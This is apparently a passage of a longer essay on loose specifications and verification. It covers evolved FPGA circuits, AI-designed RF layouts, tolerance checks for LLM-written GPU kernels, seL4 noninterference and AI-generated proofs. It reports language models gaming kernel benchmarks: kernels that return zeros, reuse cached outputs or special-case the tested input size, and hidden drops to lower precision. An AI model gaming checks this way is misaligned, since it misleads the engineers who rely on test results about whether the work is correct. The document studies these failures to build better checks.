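Thompson used an FPGA, a chip with a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections a user can set. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 cells. A clock would have made this trivial, but Thompson provided none. A signal passes through a cell in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts more than 20,000 times as long. A genetic algorithm began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and repeatedly combined and altered the best ones.

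After about 4,100 generations, the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Thompson then held as many cells as possible at a constant value and found that only 32 affected the result. Some of these had no connected path to the output and probably influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic fields, which digital designers work to keep too weak to matter.

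The circuit worked over the laboratory's 10-degree temperature range during the experiment. When the chip was at 23.5 °C or 43 °C, one of the tones produced an unsteady output. Thompson also moved the design to another area of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored a perfect score. Thompson suspected that a different chip would cause similar trouble, but did not test one.

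Thompson argues that a human designer would probably have needed much more silicon, but admits that a genius might prove this wrong. There was no conventional circuit for comparison. Part of any saving also came from an easier end-to-end requirement, since a commercial circuit has to work on every chip of its type and over a much wider range of temperatures. Thompson planned to add these requirements by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages.

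No rewritten contract for a single cell would capture what this circuit does, because it would have to describe the cell's effect on every nearby cell through every physical route. Thompson points out that a person designing this way would have to work with equations for all the metal and silicon at once. Conventional designers avoid this by restricting how parts interact.

### Circuits drawn as a grid of tiles

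Engineers now use AI to design radio circuits that also do without the usual building blocks. *A Survey on the Symbiosis of Artificial Intelligence and Terahertz Networks* (2026) notes that unwanted coupling between a circuit's parts matters more as the frequency rises, which makes the parts harder to treat separately. In the newer method, the designer specifies what the whole structure should do to a signal, and a program fills some of the small tiles in a grid with metal and leaves the rest empty, producing a pattern that looks like a QR code.

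Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton, who leads some of this work, said of AI-designed chips in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the AI took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks, and that the designs were more efficient than existing ones.

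In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) built a filter from a 13-by-13 grid of tiles. It passed signals up to 7 GHz with little loss and weakened those above 9.5 GHz at least a hundredfold in power, as their simulation had predicted. They didn't build a conventional filter for comparison, so the test shows that the method works but not how much it improves on conventional design.

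They also scanned the electric field above the filter to see how it works. Below 7 GHz, the signal followed a continuous path of metal, much as it would in an ordinary transmission line. Isolated tiles beside the path seemed to slow the wave, which may help explain how a filter only 0.3 wavelengths across could work. Zhou and colleagues describe the match with conventional filters as partial, and several of their explanations are tentative.

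Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate such layouts into ordinary circuit diagrams without a calculator or simulator. The model correctly identified the connections in all 22 layouts but was less accurate at predicting electrical behaviour. On eight layouts from a genetic algorithm, its average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for always guessing 50 ohms. On five random layouts, its error was 0.15. It also judged that all five layouts designed for 40 GHz were intended for frequencies between 55 and 90 GHz.

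Most of the error came from the diagrams rather than the arithmetic. Each diagram divides the metal into familiar parts with separate jobs, although the design was never modular. A reviewer who relied on such a diagram would understand the connections but could be badly wrong about the frequency.

The diagrams were still useful for repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that missed their specifications and allowed it five simulations and at most 12 changed tiles per design. It improved all seven and brought five within specification.

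Those repairs passed only in simulation. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which presents another method for designing radio circuits, warns that simulators also make errors and that designs need physical tests before anyone relies on them where safety matters.

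## Testing designs against a tolerance

Engineers who can't follow how a grid of metal tiles works can still measure what it does to a signal. Similarly, they check GPU kernels written by language models with a test program that runs the new kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Even a correct kernel may round differently, for instance because it adds numbers in another order, so the usual contract requires only that each output lie within a fixed distance, called the tolerance, of the reference output. The contract doesn't restrict how the kernel computes its outputs, which suits fusion, but choosing the tolerance is harder than it looks.

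KernelBench, a set of 250 programming problems that Anne Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a contract of this kind. The language model receives a computation written in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and has to write a faster GPU kernel for it. The test draws five random inputs of one fixed size, usually with every number between 0 and 1, and accepts the kernel if every output satisfies

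```
|output − reference| ≤ t + t × |reference|
```

The tolerance t was originally 0.01. The current version uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Researchers use the test's results to rank models and to reward them in training, so a model can learn to exploit the test's mistakes.

### A softmax that does no work

One KernelBench problem is to compute the softmax of 4,096 rows with 393,216 scores each. The weights in a row add up to 1, so the average weight is 1 / 393,216, or about 0.0000025. A tolerance of 0.01 is roughly 4,000 times that average.

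No weight comes close to the tolerance either. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718 and average about 1.718. The largest weight is therefore about

```
2.718 / (393,216 × 1.718) ≈ 0.000004
```

A kernel that returns zero everywhere is wrong by at most 0.000004, so it passes. It would pass with a tolerance of 0.0001 too.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found two such kernels among their own 16-bit results. One split each row into chunks of 1,024 scores and applied softmax to each chunk separately. The weights in each chunk added up to 1, so those in each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The weights were about 384 times too large but still only about 0.001, well within the tolerance of 0.01. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.74, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues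 thought it was their best result.

The other kernel wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and scored a speedup of 283. They investigated it only because that speedup implied moving data faster than any GPU can. In all, an output of all zeros passed 4 of the 60 problems they examined at the 16-bit tolerance and 2 at the 32-bit tolerance.

Checking that each row adds up to 1 shows that both kernels are wrong, as does dividing the error by the size of the correct output. It is easy to write a test whose outputs are too small for its tolerance. When Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, the largest output in one problem was at first 0.0125, barely above the tolerance.

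### Faults that a loose check misses

For *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) collected 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted faults of a kind language models make. Two softmax kernels mishandled incomplete blocks, and two normalisation kernels left out a square root. Others dropped a factor of 0.5, doubled a number inside a function, used a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.01, overwrote a running total instead of adding to it, or failed to scale the attention scores. According to Sarkar, testers typically set tolerances 10 to 1,000 times looser than the kernels' measured error.

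One of the softmax faults appears only at certain row lengths. Suppose a kernel handles scores in blocks of four and a row has three scores, all 0. Each weight should be 1/3. A correct kernel fills the empty place with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty kernel fills it with 0, whose exponential is 1, so each weight comes out as 1/4. A row of 256 scores leaves no empty place, so the fault has no effect.

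Sarkar's replacement check varies the sizes, computes the reference with 64-bit numbers, and sets a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. It caught all nine faults and passed all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar later added a correct attention kernel and one that fails to rescale its old sums when the running maximum rises, and the check classified both correctly on five types of GPU.

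A fixed-size check passed all nine faulty kernels, but some of their errors look too large to pass KernelBench. GELU, a function that neural networks apply to single numbers, turns 1 into 0.84. Without its factor of 0.5, it returns 1.68, an error that a tolerance of 0.01 would catch. So these kernels aren't evidence of how often KernelBench is wrong.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, provide an estimate. They made thousands of small changes to correct kernels and kept 7,384 faulty versions that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's five inputs, with the original tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9 percent of them:

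| Type of fault | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as plus instead of minus | 8.7% |
| Reading the wrong position in an array | 14.4% |
| Mishandling the edges of the data | 22.9% |
| Missing synchronisation between threads | 27.8% |
| Lost precision, such as rounding to 16 bits | 78.6% |

The tolerance explains most of the last row, but some faults go undetected for another reason. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so it has no effect on the test inputs, which are between 0 and 1. A kernel that leaves it out therefore gives exactly the right answer in every test.

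### When the tolerance is too tight

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *KernelBench-Verified* that the newer tolerance of 0.0001 is too strict. They say it suits two PyTorch programs that add numbers in the same order but rejects valid kernels that add them in a different order. Rounding errors partly cancel, so the typical error of a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. They estimate a relative error of 0.00012 for a sum of a million terms and up to 0.0006 after several steps, so they use a tolerance of 0.001.

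Their first figure is double what it should be, because they give 2^−24 as 0.000000119 when it is about 0.00000006. With the right value, a single sum of a million terms would typically be off by 0.00006, which is within the tolerance of 0.0001. So the argument depends on kernels that chain several steps.

They tested seven language models in May 2026, with five attempts at each problem. These are the results on the 100 problems that involve a single operation, with speeds relative to PyTorch:

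| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Correct at 0.0001 | Speed at 0.001 | Speed at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

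The stricter tolerance made most models look less accurate but faster. Zhang and colleagues explain that it mainly removed problems involving large sums, on which the kernels tended to be slow. The effect was smaller on complete neural networks, where GPT-5.5's share of correct kernels fell only from 96 to 90 percent.

The table shows how much the verdict depends on the tolerance, but it can't show that the rejected kernels were valid. Some may have failed only because they added numbers in a different order, while others may have lost precision that users need.

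Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives a clearer case of a correct kernel failing. A normalisation kernel returned 0.00146484, very close to the precise answer of 0.00146491. The 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24 percent too high, so the test rejected the kernel even though it was more accurate than the reference. In Shi's tests of one kernel library, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24 percent of the correct runs.

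On two KernelBench problems, the reference fails its own tolerance. Du and colleagues found that its 32-bit output differed from its 64-bit output by more than 0.01, and in one case by as much as 0.74. They conclude that the test can't meaningfully judge any 32-bit kernel on either problem.

False alarms seem to lead engineers to loosen their tests. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that their developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a program for running language models, had a tolerance of 0.5 for most cases and missed a memory error that corrupted the output.

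### Why one number can't suit every input

Adding 1,000,000.3 and −999,999.3 should give 1. Near a million, 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so storing a number that size can introduce an error of up to 0.03. For an answer of 1, KernelBench's formula with t = 0.01 allows an error of only 0.02, so a correct calculation could fail. If the terms are instead about 0.5 each, rounding changes the answer by less than a ten-millionth, and the same tolerance is more than 100,000 times looser than necessary.

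Shi measured this effect on a normalisation kernel that computes gradients. On ordinary random inputs, a tolerance of 0.00625 was enough for every correct version to pass. Rows with values close to zero needed a tolerance of 0.125, because the kernel then divides by a very small number, which magnifies rounding errors. A single tolerance that accepts correct kernels on both kinds of input is therefore 20 times looser than the ordinary inputs need.

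### Optimisers use the room they get

Such gaps matter more when designs are being optimised for speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents optimised GPU kernels. Their most common exploit, found in 259 kernels (6.4 percent of submissions), was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result back at the end.

Rounding to the usual 16-bit format changes a number near 1 by up to 0.0005. A tolerance of 0.0001 would catch many such errors, while 0.001 would miss them. But if Zhang and colleagues are right that valid 32-bit kernels can be off by 0.0006, no single tolerance can separate those kernels from ones that round to 16 bits.

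A kernel can also skip the calculation. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a language model trained to write fast kernels learned to store an old output and return it for new inputs. These kernels should have failed the test, but in a few cases the old output was close enough to the correct one to pass.

GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in KernelBench's ReLU problem that no tolerance could prevent. If the input had exactly the size used in the test, its kernel returned the input unchanged. This was 374 times as fast as PyTorch and exactly right for positive numbers. The kernel computed ReLU for inputs of any other size, so varying the size would not have exposed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues caught it by reversing the signs of the inputs. They also test kernels with inputs multiplied by 3 or by 0.01.

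Some incorrect kernels still pass the tests. In one problem, the kernel must multiply each prediction in a large table by the label for its column, calculate an error and average the errors. Kimi K2.6's kernel used the label for the row instead. Almost all of the terms, about a billion in total, used the wrong label, but with random data the average was nearly equal to the correct one. The kernel passed on all four kinds of input at a tolerance of 0.001 and ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

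All of these kernels satisfied the contract as the test enforced it. Whoever wrote the softmax test presumably meant "compute the softmax, with ordinary rounding errors", but the written contract allowed any answer within 0.01, including zero. A better tolerance would allow little more than the differences between implementations that the engineers want to permit.

### Deriving the tolerance

Shi's tool, numoracle, tests kernels against a tolerance. An engineer writes the exact calculation, usually in fewer than 30 lines, and specifies where a kernel must round, which number formats it must use, and how accurate functions such as the exponential must be. The engineer leaves open the order of additions and how the work is divided into tiles. Any kernel that follows these rules counts as correct, and the tool calculates how far its output could plausibly be from the exact answer.

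For a sum of n terms, the tolerance has roughly this form:

```
tolerance = k × √n × u × (|x_1| + ... + |x_n|)
```

Here u is the largest relative error from one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers, and k controls how often a correct kernel may fail. If the terms are a thousand times smaller, so is the tolerance, which prevents a block of zeros from passing as a softmax. If large terms cancel, the tolerance stays wide because it depends on their sizes before cancellation. An extra rounding to 16 bits breaks the rules, and the kernel fails if the resulting error exceeds the tolerance.

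Shi tested the tool on 13 operations from three kernel libraries. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while a fixed tolerance of 0.01 caught 76. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. The fixed tolerance rejected 208 of 3,600 correct runs, nearly all from vLLM.

The derived tolerance still assumes that rounding errors are random and average to zero, which may not hold when many inputs are identical. The verdict also depends on the engineer's rules being correct. On some extreme inputs, the tool couldn't calculate a usable tolerance and reported "inconclusive". A check typically took 83 times as long as the kernel, which is acceptable in testing but far too slow for every run.

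### Checks that need no tolerance

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, combine derived tolerances with checks that need no tolerance. They run a kernel five times on the same input and require the outputs to match bit for bit. They put NaN and infinity at known places in the input and require the output to have them wherever the reference output does. They also check that a second call doesn't reuse the memory that holds the first call's result. One matrix multiplication kernel failed this last check, and its recorded fourfold speedup came from reusing that memory.

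The verifier found at least one violation in 62.1 percent of 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted, and 39.5 percent failed a check that does not depend on the tolerance. The verifier rejected 1,487 of the 2,472 kernels that KernelBench's original check accepted, and accepted only 14 that KernelBench's check rejected.

How many of these kernels are faulty depends on the end-to-end requirement. Of the 1,043 kernels in the 39.5 percent, 868 failed the test with NaN and infinity. Without that test, the share falls to 8.7 percent. Engineers who train models rely on NaN as a sign of failure, so a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number can hide a problem. Other users may never have NaN or infinity in their inputs. Shah and Shrestha count the NaN and infinity failures as violations because the kernels are supposed to replace specific PyTorch modules.

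Requiring identical bits can be too strict as well. FlashAttention-4's normal backward pass isn't repeatable, so it could fail such a check, yet many users accept that. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright and 8 wrong only under a strict enough tolerance. The strictest checks didn't cover the other 7.

The repairs changed the verdicts as follows:

| Repair | Difference from the looser check | Correct kernels rejected |
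|---|---|---|
| Sarkar: 64-bit reference and varied sizes | Caught 9 faulty kernels out of 9, instead of none | 0 of 15 |
| Zhang and colleagues: four kinds of input | Rejected kernels that had passed on 35 of 250 problems | Not measured |
| Shi: derived tolerances | Caught 116 of 124 faults instead of 76 | 0 of 33,960 runs per GPU |
| Shah and Shrestha: twelve kinds of check | Rejected 1,487 of 2,472 kernels that had passed | 0 of 7 |

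The counts come from different kernels and faults, so we can't use them to rank the repairs. The seven correct kernels in the last row were Shah and Shrestha's own, and they had used six of them to set the verifier's tolerances.

### Would a tighter tolerance be enough?

The simplest response is to keep the ordinary test and tighten its tolerance. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, set tolerances based on the measured errors of correct kernels. For one attention kernel, the new tolerance was 2,184 times tighter. With the new tolerances, the test caught 82.4 percent of faulty runs, up from 73.2 percent, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, whereas the old tolerances had rejected none.

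Shi tuned 400 configurations to give fixed tolerances a better chance. Among those that rejected at most 1 percent of correct runs on every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 faults in one library, while the derived tolerances caught 50. A fixed tolerance could catch that many only by rejecting at least 12 percent of correct runs on the main inputs.

Tightening the tolerance helps. Du and colleagues calculated that Zhang and colleagues' test catches 8.5 percentage points more faults than KernelBench's original test. They attribute 4.5 of those points to lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001. The new inputs account for the other 4. But Shah and Shrestha found that 1,263 of the kernels they rejected would still pass KernelBench's newer test, which has a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

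Better inputs can catch considerably more faults at the same tolerance. Du and colleagues chose two inputs for each problem and caught 98.0 percent of their faults at a tolerance of 0.01, compared with 83.1 percent for KernelBench's five random inputs. They caught 94.8 percent of the faults that they hadn't used to choose the inputs. The 98.0 and 94.8 percent figures overstate the method's success, because the researchers counted only faults that some input could expose.

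Extreme inputs bring back the opposite error, the rejection of correct kernels. Du and colleagues reconstructed Sarkar's method from its description and found 107 such rejections when they used very large numbers. Sarkar's own tests had none, so the reconstruction may differ from the original.

Testers can also check each module separately. Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *MKEvolve*, planted faults in a block of a language model that used 16-bit numbers. A tolerance of 0.01 on the final output rejected every correct run. A tolerance of 0.1 passed every correct run but caught only 65 of 120 faulty ones. Setting a separate tolerance for each module's output caught 100 of the faulty runs and still passed every correct one.

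One of the faults was an approximate version of GELU. The error was easy to detect immediately after the GELU step, but by the end of the block its effect could be smaller than the rounding errors of correct runs, so no tolerance on the final output could reliably reveal it. If users care only about the final output, they may not mind this approximation, and the module's contract is then over-specified.

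A fused kernel normally doesn't store the values that Yoo and colleagues compared, so testers would usually have to check the modules before fusing them.

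## Proving and reviewing loose contracts

A kernel that returned only zeros could pass KernelBench's softmax test because the contract allowed it. More careful testing against the same contract would not have revealed the problem. An audit therefore has to show both that the design does only what its contract allows and that everything the contract allows is safe.

### Checking the design and checking the contract

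Let D be the set of input-output pairs that a design can produce, C the pairs that its contract allows, and H the hazardous pairs, which could cause harm. The auditor has to show that

```
D ⊆ C             (checking the design)
C ∩ H is empty    (checking the contract)
```

Together these imply that the design never produces a hazardous pair.

When engineers loosen a contract, C grows. Any design that met the old contract also meets the new one, so old proofs remain valid, and the new contract is often easier for new designs to meet. But any pair they add to C might be in H.

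Suppose a controller for a greenhouse heater receives the temperature in whole degrees, from 0 to 40, and returns a power level in whole percentages, from 0 to 100. A strict contract fixes one power level for each temperature, so it permits 41 pairs of temperature and power. If the contract instead allows any level within 5 points of the original, it permits up to 451 pairs. One of them may be 5 percent power at 38 degrees, when the heater should be off.

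A larger contract can still be quicker to read. "Keep the heater off above 30 degrees and use any power otherwise" allows more than 3,000 pairs, yet one sentence can show that it prevents heating on a hot day. It also lets the controller leave the heater off in a frost, which a reviewer thinking about overheating could easily miss. The compiler that deleted the null check in Linux also met its contract.

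### A contract that allows any bit

This method works for hazards that appear in a single run, such as a heater that is on when it should be off. It fails for secrecy, because a single output doesn't show whether it depended on a secret.

Suppose a module holds a secret bit and has to return one bit, and its contract allows either value. These implementations all meet the contract:

| Implementation | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | What an observer learns |
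|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Always return 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Toss a coin | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| Return the secret | 0 | 1 | The secret |
| Return the opposite | 1 | 0 | The secret |

If a contract allows a module to return any bit, a module that returns a secret bit is a valid refinement of it. Someone who knows only the contract learns nothing about the secret from an output of 0, since either secret could have produced it, but someone who knows that the module returns the secret can read it from the output. A module can therefore leak a secret even when its refinement proof is correct.

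No set of allowed input-output pairs can permit both "always return 0" and "always return 1" while excluding a module that leaks the secret. The first needs the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second needs (0, 1) and (1, 1). A contract with all four pairs also allows the module to return the secret. The designers have to fix the output at one value or add a requirement that compares runs, such as "the output must not change when only the secret changes".

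Testing the outputs may not reveal the leak either. A module could flip the secret bit whenever the next bit of a random key is 1. Its outputs would then look random to anyone without the key.

A fusion tool can leak secrets by accident, because it may choose whichever allowed output takes the least circuitry to produce. In the halving example, the smallest circuit could leave the last binary digit at whatever value was already on the wire. If that value came from a password and an outsider can read the digit, the circuit leaks information about the password.

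### How the seL4 team removed freedom

This problem arose in the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel. The kernel can divide a computer into partitions whose programs should not learn one another's secrets. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues then proved in their paper *seL4* that the kernel limits the flow of information between partitions.

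They wanted to prove this about the specification and let refinement carry the result over to the 8,830 lines of C, which they estimated would take about a tenth of the effort of working on the C directly. For that to work, no valid refinement could be allowed to leak. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, give a condition that ensures this. Simplified, it is:

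```
if states s and t look the same to partition p,
then every result the specification allows from s
looks the same to p as every result it allows from t
```

(The full condition also compares the scheduler's records, and the state of the running partition if that partition may send information to p.)

When s and t are the same state, the condition requires any two results from that state to look the same to p. The specification can therefore leave a choice open only where no partition can observe the outcome.

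The team proved the condition for 98 percent of the specification's functions in under 15 person-months. The remaining functions left choices open that the real kernel might make using confidential data. In several cases, the C code did base choices visible to programs on data in the kernel's memory that the specification didn't mention. The team had to describe these choices exactly and then repair the earlier proofs.

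Scheduling was one such choice. Suppose a specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. A kernel could meet that specification and still run a program in partition 1 only when partition 2 is idle, which would leak partition 2's activity to partition 1. The team added a scheduler that gives each partition fixed periods in a fixed order and uses priorities only within a partition. They could not complete the security proof until the specification described this scheduler fully.

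The project took about 51 person-months. Nearly half of that, 23 person-months, went into removing freedom from the contract by making the specification more exact. The security proof took 26 and the scheduler took 2.

The C code hardly changed, however. Outside the scheduler, the team made one minor change, only to simplify the proof. The exact specification mostly recorded what the code already did, so the team could tighten it without slowing the kernel. Engineers who want to write a faster kernel to the same specification now have fewer options. They can still choose, for example, how to number address spaces internally, because the kernel never reveals those numbers.

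The general kernel still allowed some leaks, which the team excluded by restricting how people configure it. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could sometimes detect that another had dropped its reference. The proof assumes the system keeps a spare copy of each shared reference where no partition can delete it.

seL4's proof does not cover timing. A program can make its partition overrun by calling the kernel just before its period ends, and the partitions also share processor caches. This gap matters because the purpose of fusion is to change how long a program takes, and a proof like seL4's would not show whether a fused program reveals more information through its timing than the separate modules did.

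### Deep specifications

Some researchers want contracts to be more complete in general, not only where secrecy is at stake. Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *Position paper*, argue for "deep" specifications, which are rich, two-sided, formal and live. According to *DeepSpec workshop 2019 Intro* (2019), a rich specification precisely expresses the intended behaviour of complex software. Both implementers and clients use a two-sided one. A formal specification is mathematically rigorous, and a live one has tools that automatically check it against the code instead of a model.

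In 2015, Zhong Shao's group at Yale used a stronger definition in *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers*. Any two implementations of a deep specification had to behave the same way in every client program, so the specification had to capture everything a client could observe.

When the contract is "return the median", the Yale definition lets implementers sort the list or use selection, since clients get the same number either way. But it rules out the contract "return any free file number", because one kernel might return 3 and another 7. POSIX's lowest-number rule meets the definition, although that rule kept `open` from scaling on 80 cores.

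The four features that Appel and colleagues list don't require this much. A contract can state precisely and formally that the kernel may return any free number. The kernel's developers then prove that it returns a free number, and an application's developers prove that their program works with any free number. The second proof is useful to an auditor because it shows that the kernel's freedom to choose doesn't harm that application.

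So only the stronger form of deep specification conflicts with implementers' freedom, and only over choices that clients can see. The secrecy proof for seL4 excluded the same choices.

### Freedom that nobody uses

Implementers can lose a freedom that the contract still grants. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that once an interface has enough users, some of them will depend on any behaviour they can observe, whatever the contract promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. If a kernel could return any free number but returned the lowest one for ten years, some programs would rely on that, and returning a different one would break them.

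Langley and colleagues report that Google's engineers changed a single flag in the unencrypted part of QUIC's packet header. A firewall had been using the old value to recognise QUIC traffic, and users behind it began to lose packets. QUIC encrypts most of its header partly to prevent network devices from depending on it in this way.

Another defence is to vary, from the start, the behaviour that the contract leaves open. The Go programming language deliberately varies the order in which a program goes through the entries of a map, its built-in hash table. A program that relies on one order is then likely to fail while its author is still testing it.

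Such variation makes leaks harder to check for, because a reviewer can't distinguish random choices from an encrypted secret. The developers could instead derive every choice from a seed that the reviewer knows. The order would still vary from run to run, but the reviewer could recompute it to confirm that nothing else influenced it.

### Four forms of loose contract

Contracts can leave freedom in several ways, and they differ in how much work an audit takes:

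| Form | What it permits | Checking the design | Checking the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered set of results | The right items in any order | Show that no item is missing, added or repeated | Show that no client relies on the order |
| Error bound | Any number close enough to the right one | Bound the error for every input | Show that later steps don't magnify the error |
| Invariant | Any change that keeps a stated rule true | Show that each operation keeps the rule | Show that the rule excludes every hazard |
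| Fast path with a check and a fallback | Any method, if its result passes the check | Prove the check and the fallback | Show that every result that passes is safe |

A module that returns an unordered set can hide information in the order of the items. Ten search results have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode 21 secret bits in one reply. With 35 results, the order could carry a 128-bit encryption key. A module can also hide information within an error bound. If a total may be off by 5 in either direction and the module returns it to the nearest 0.01, about 1,000 answers are acceptable, enough to encode 9 bits.

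Invariants are usually short, and reviewers can often understand them without reading the code. But they may permit far more than their writers realise. The online banking project proved that its system conserves money. If two accounts hold $100 and $50, a transfer of $20 should leave $80 and $70. Leaving $0 and $150 would also conserve money, so the project needed other rules too.

A fast path with a check gives implementers the most freedom. Suppose a module has to find a square root to within a stated error. It can produce a guess by any method, square it and compare the result with the input. If the two are too far apart, it runs a slower method that somebody has proved correct. The auditor never has to study the guessing method, even if an AI system wrote it and nobody understands it.

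The attention kernel that recomputes a tile when its fixed shift fails has this form. But the check must detect every unacceptable result, and many computations have no quick check like squaring. An observer may also be able to tell from the timing which path ran. The seL4 kernel has a fast path for messages between programs, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues include a formal proof of it in their account of the kernel's verification.

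### Proofs about relaxed programs

Proving error bounds and other loose guarantees requires comparing two programs. Michael Carbin, Rinard and colleagues developed a method for this in 2012 in *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs*. A developer starts with an ordinary program and marks where a relaxed version may behave differently.

One of their examples is a search engine that returns fewer results when its server is busy. In simplified form, the developer writes:

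```
old_limit = limit
relax limit such that
    if old_limit ≤ 10 then limit = old_limit
    else limit ≥ 10
```

The original program does not change `limit`, while the relaxed program may set it to any value that satisfies the condition. The developer then proves that if the original shows fewer than ten results, the relaxed program shows the same number, and that otherwise the relaxed program shows at least ten.

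Another example is a program that looks for the largest number in a column while reading from unreliable memory, where each reading may be wrong by up to e. No reading can exceed the true maximum by more than e, and the reading of the largest number can fall short by at most e, so the program's answer is within e of the true maximum.

For a column of 4.0, 7.0 and 6.9 with e = 0.1, the program might read 4.0, 6.9 and 7.0. Its answer of 7.0 is well within the bound, but it places the largest number in the third row instead of the second. If a later step uses the row rather than the value, the error bound doesn't protect against this mistake. An auditor checking the contract has to look for such steps.

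The method saves effort because developers do most of the reasoning on the original program. If they have proved that it never reads outside an array, and the relaxed choices don't affect the array index, the same result holds for the relaxed program. Carbin and colleagues proved that their rules are sound using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

### Verified fast-math

Relaxed floating-point rules raise the same questions for compilers. CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the language ML, has a machine-checked proof that it preserves each program's behaviour. The usual form of that proof does not allow the compiler to regroup floating-point additions.

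In 2019, Heiko Becker and colleagues presented Icing, a language that lets programmers mark the expressions where the compiler may apply such changes. A marked expression stands for every result that a list of permitted rewrites could produce, and the compiler has to prove only that its result is one of them. Becker and colleagues included several rewrites from GCC's `-ffast-math` and connected their verified compiler to CakeML. A programmer can leave Kahan summation unmarked so that the compiler keeps the correction that `-ffast-math` deletes.

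Icing's proof checks the design, but the design may permit very inaccurate answers. In the 32-bit example from the discussion of attention kernels, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 gives 1 or 0, depending on the grouping. If the programmer allows regrouping, both answers are permitted, and a compiler that returns 0 counts as correct.

Becker and colleagues addressed this in 2022 in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML*. For inputs within stated ranges, their system, RealCake, proves a bound on the difference between the source program's result, calculated with real numbers, and the output of the optimised machine code. A reviewer can then read one error bound instead of considering every possible regrouping. For the three numbers above, any valid bound would have to be at least 1, so the reviewer would know that the answer might be useless.

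### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, few projects could spare the labor for such proofs. seL4's original proof took 25 person-years, or about one person-year for every 350 lines of C. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

AI has greatly reduced the effort that proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and proved, in effect, that no input up to a set size could cause a crash.

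According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), РБК-Украина's news report on the project, Rocq checked all the proofs, which cover 239 entry points. One bug Claude found along the way appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it. The proofs apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux.

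Accounts of the proofs' total length differ. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the figure in the title, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines. Even the lower figure is about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could review, but people don't need to read the proofs because a small program checks every step.

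However, these contracts are very loose. A decompression library that never crashes but always returns the wrong file would satisfy them. They rule out an important class of security holes but allow almost any other behavior.

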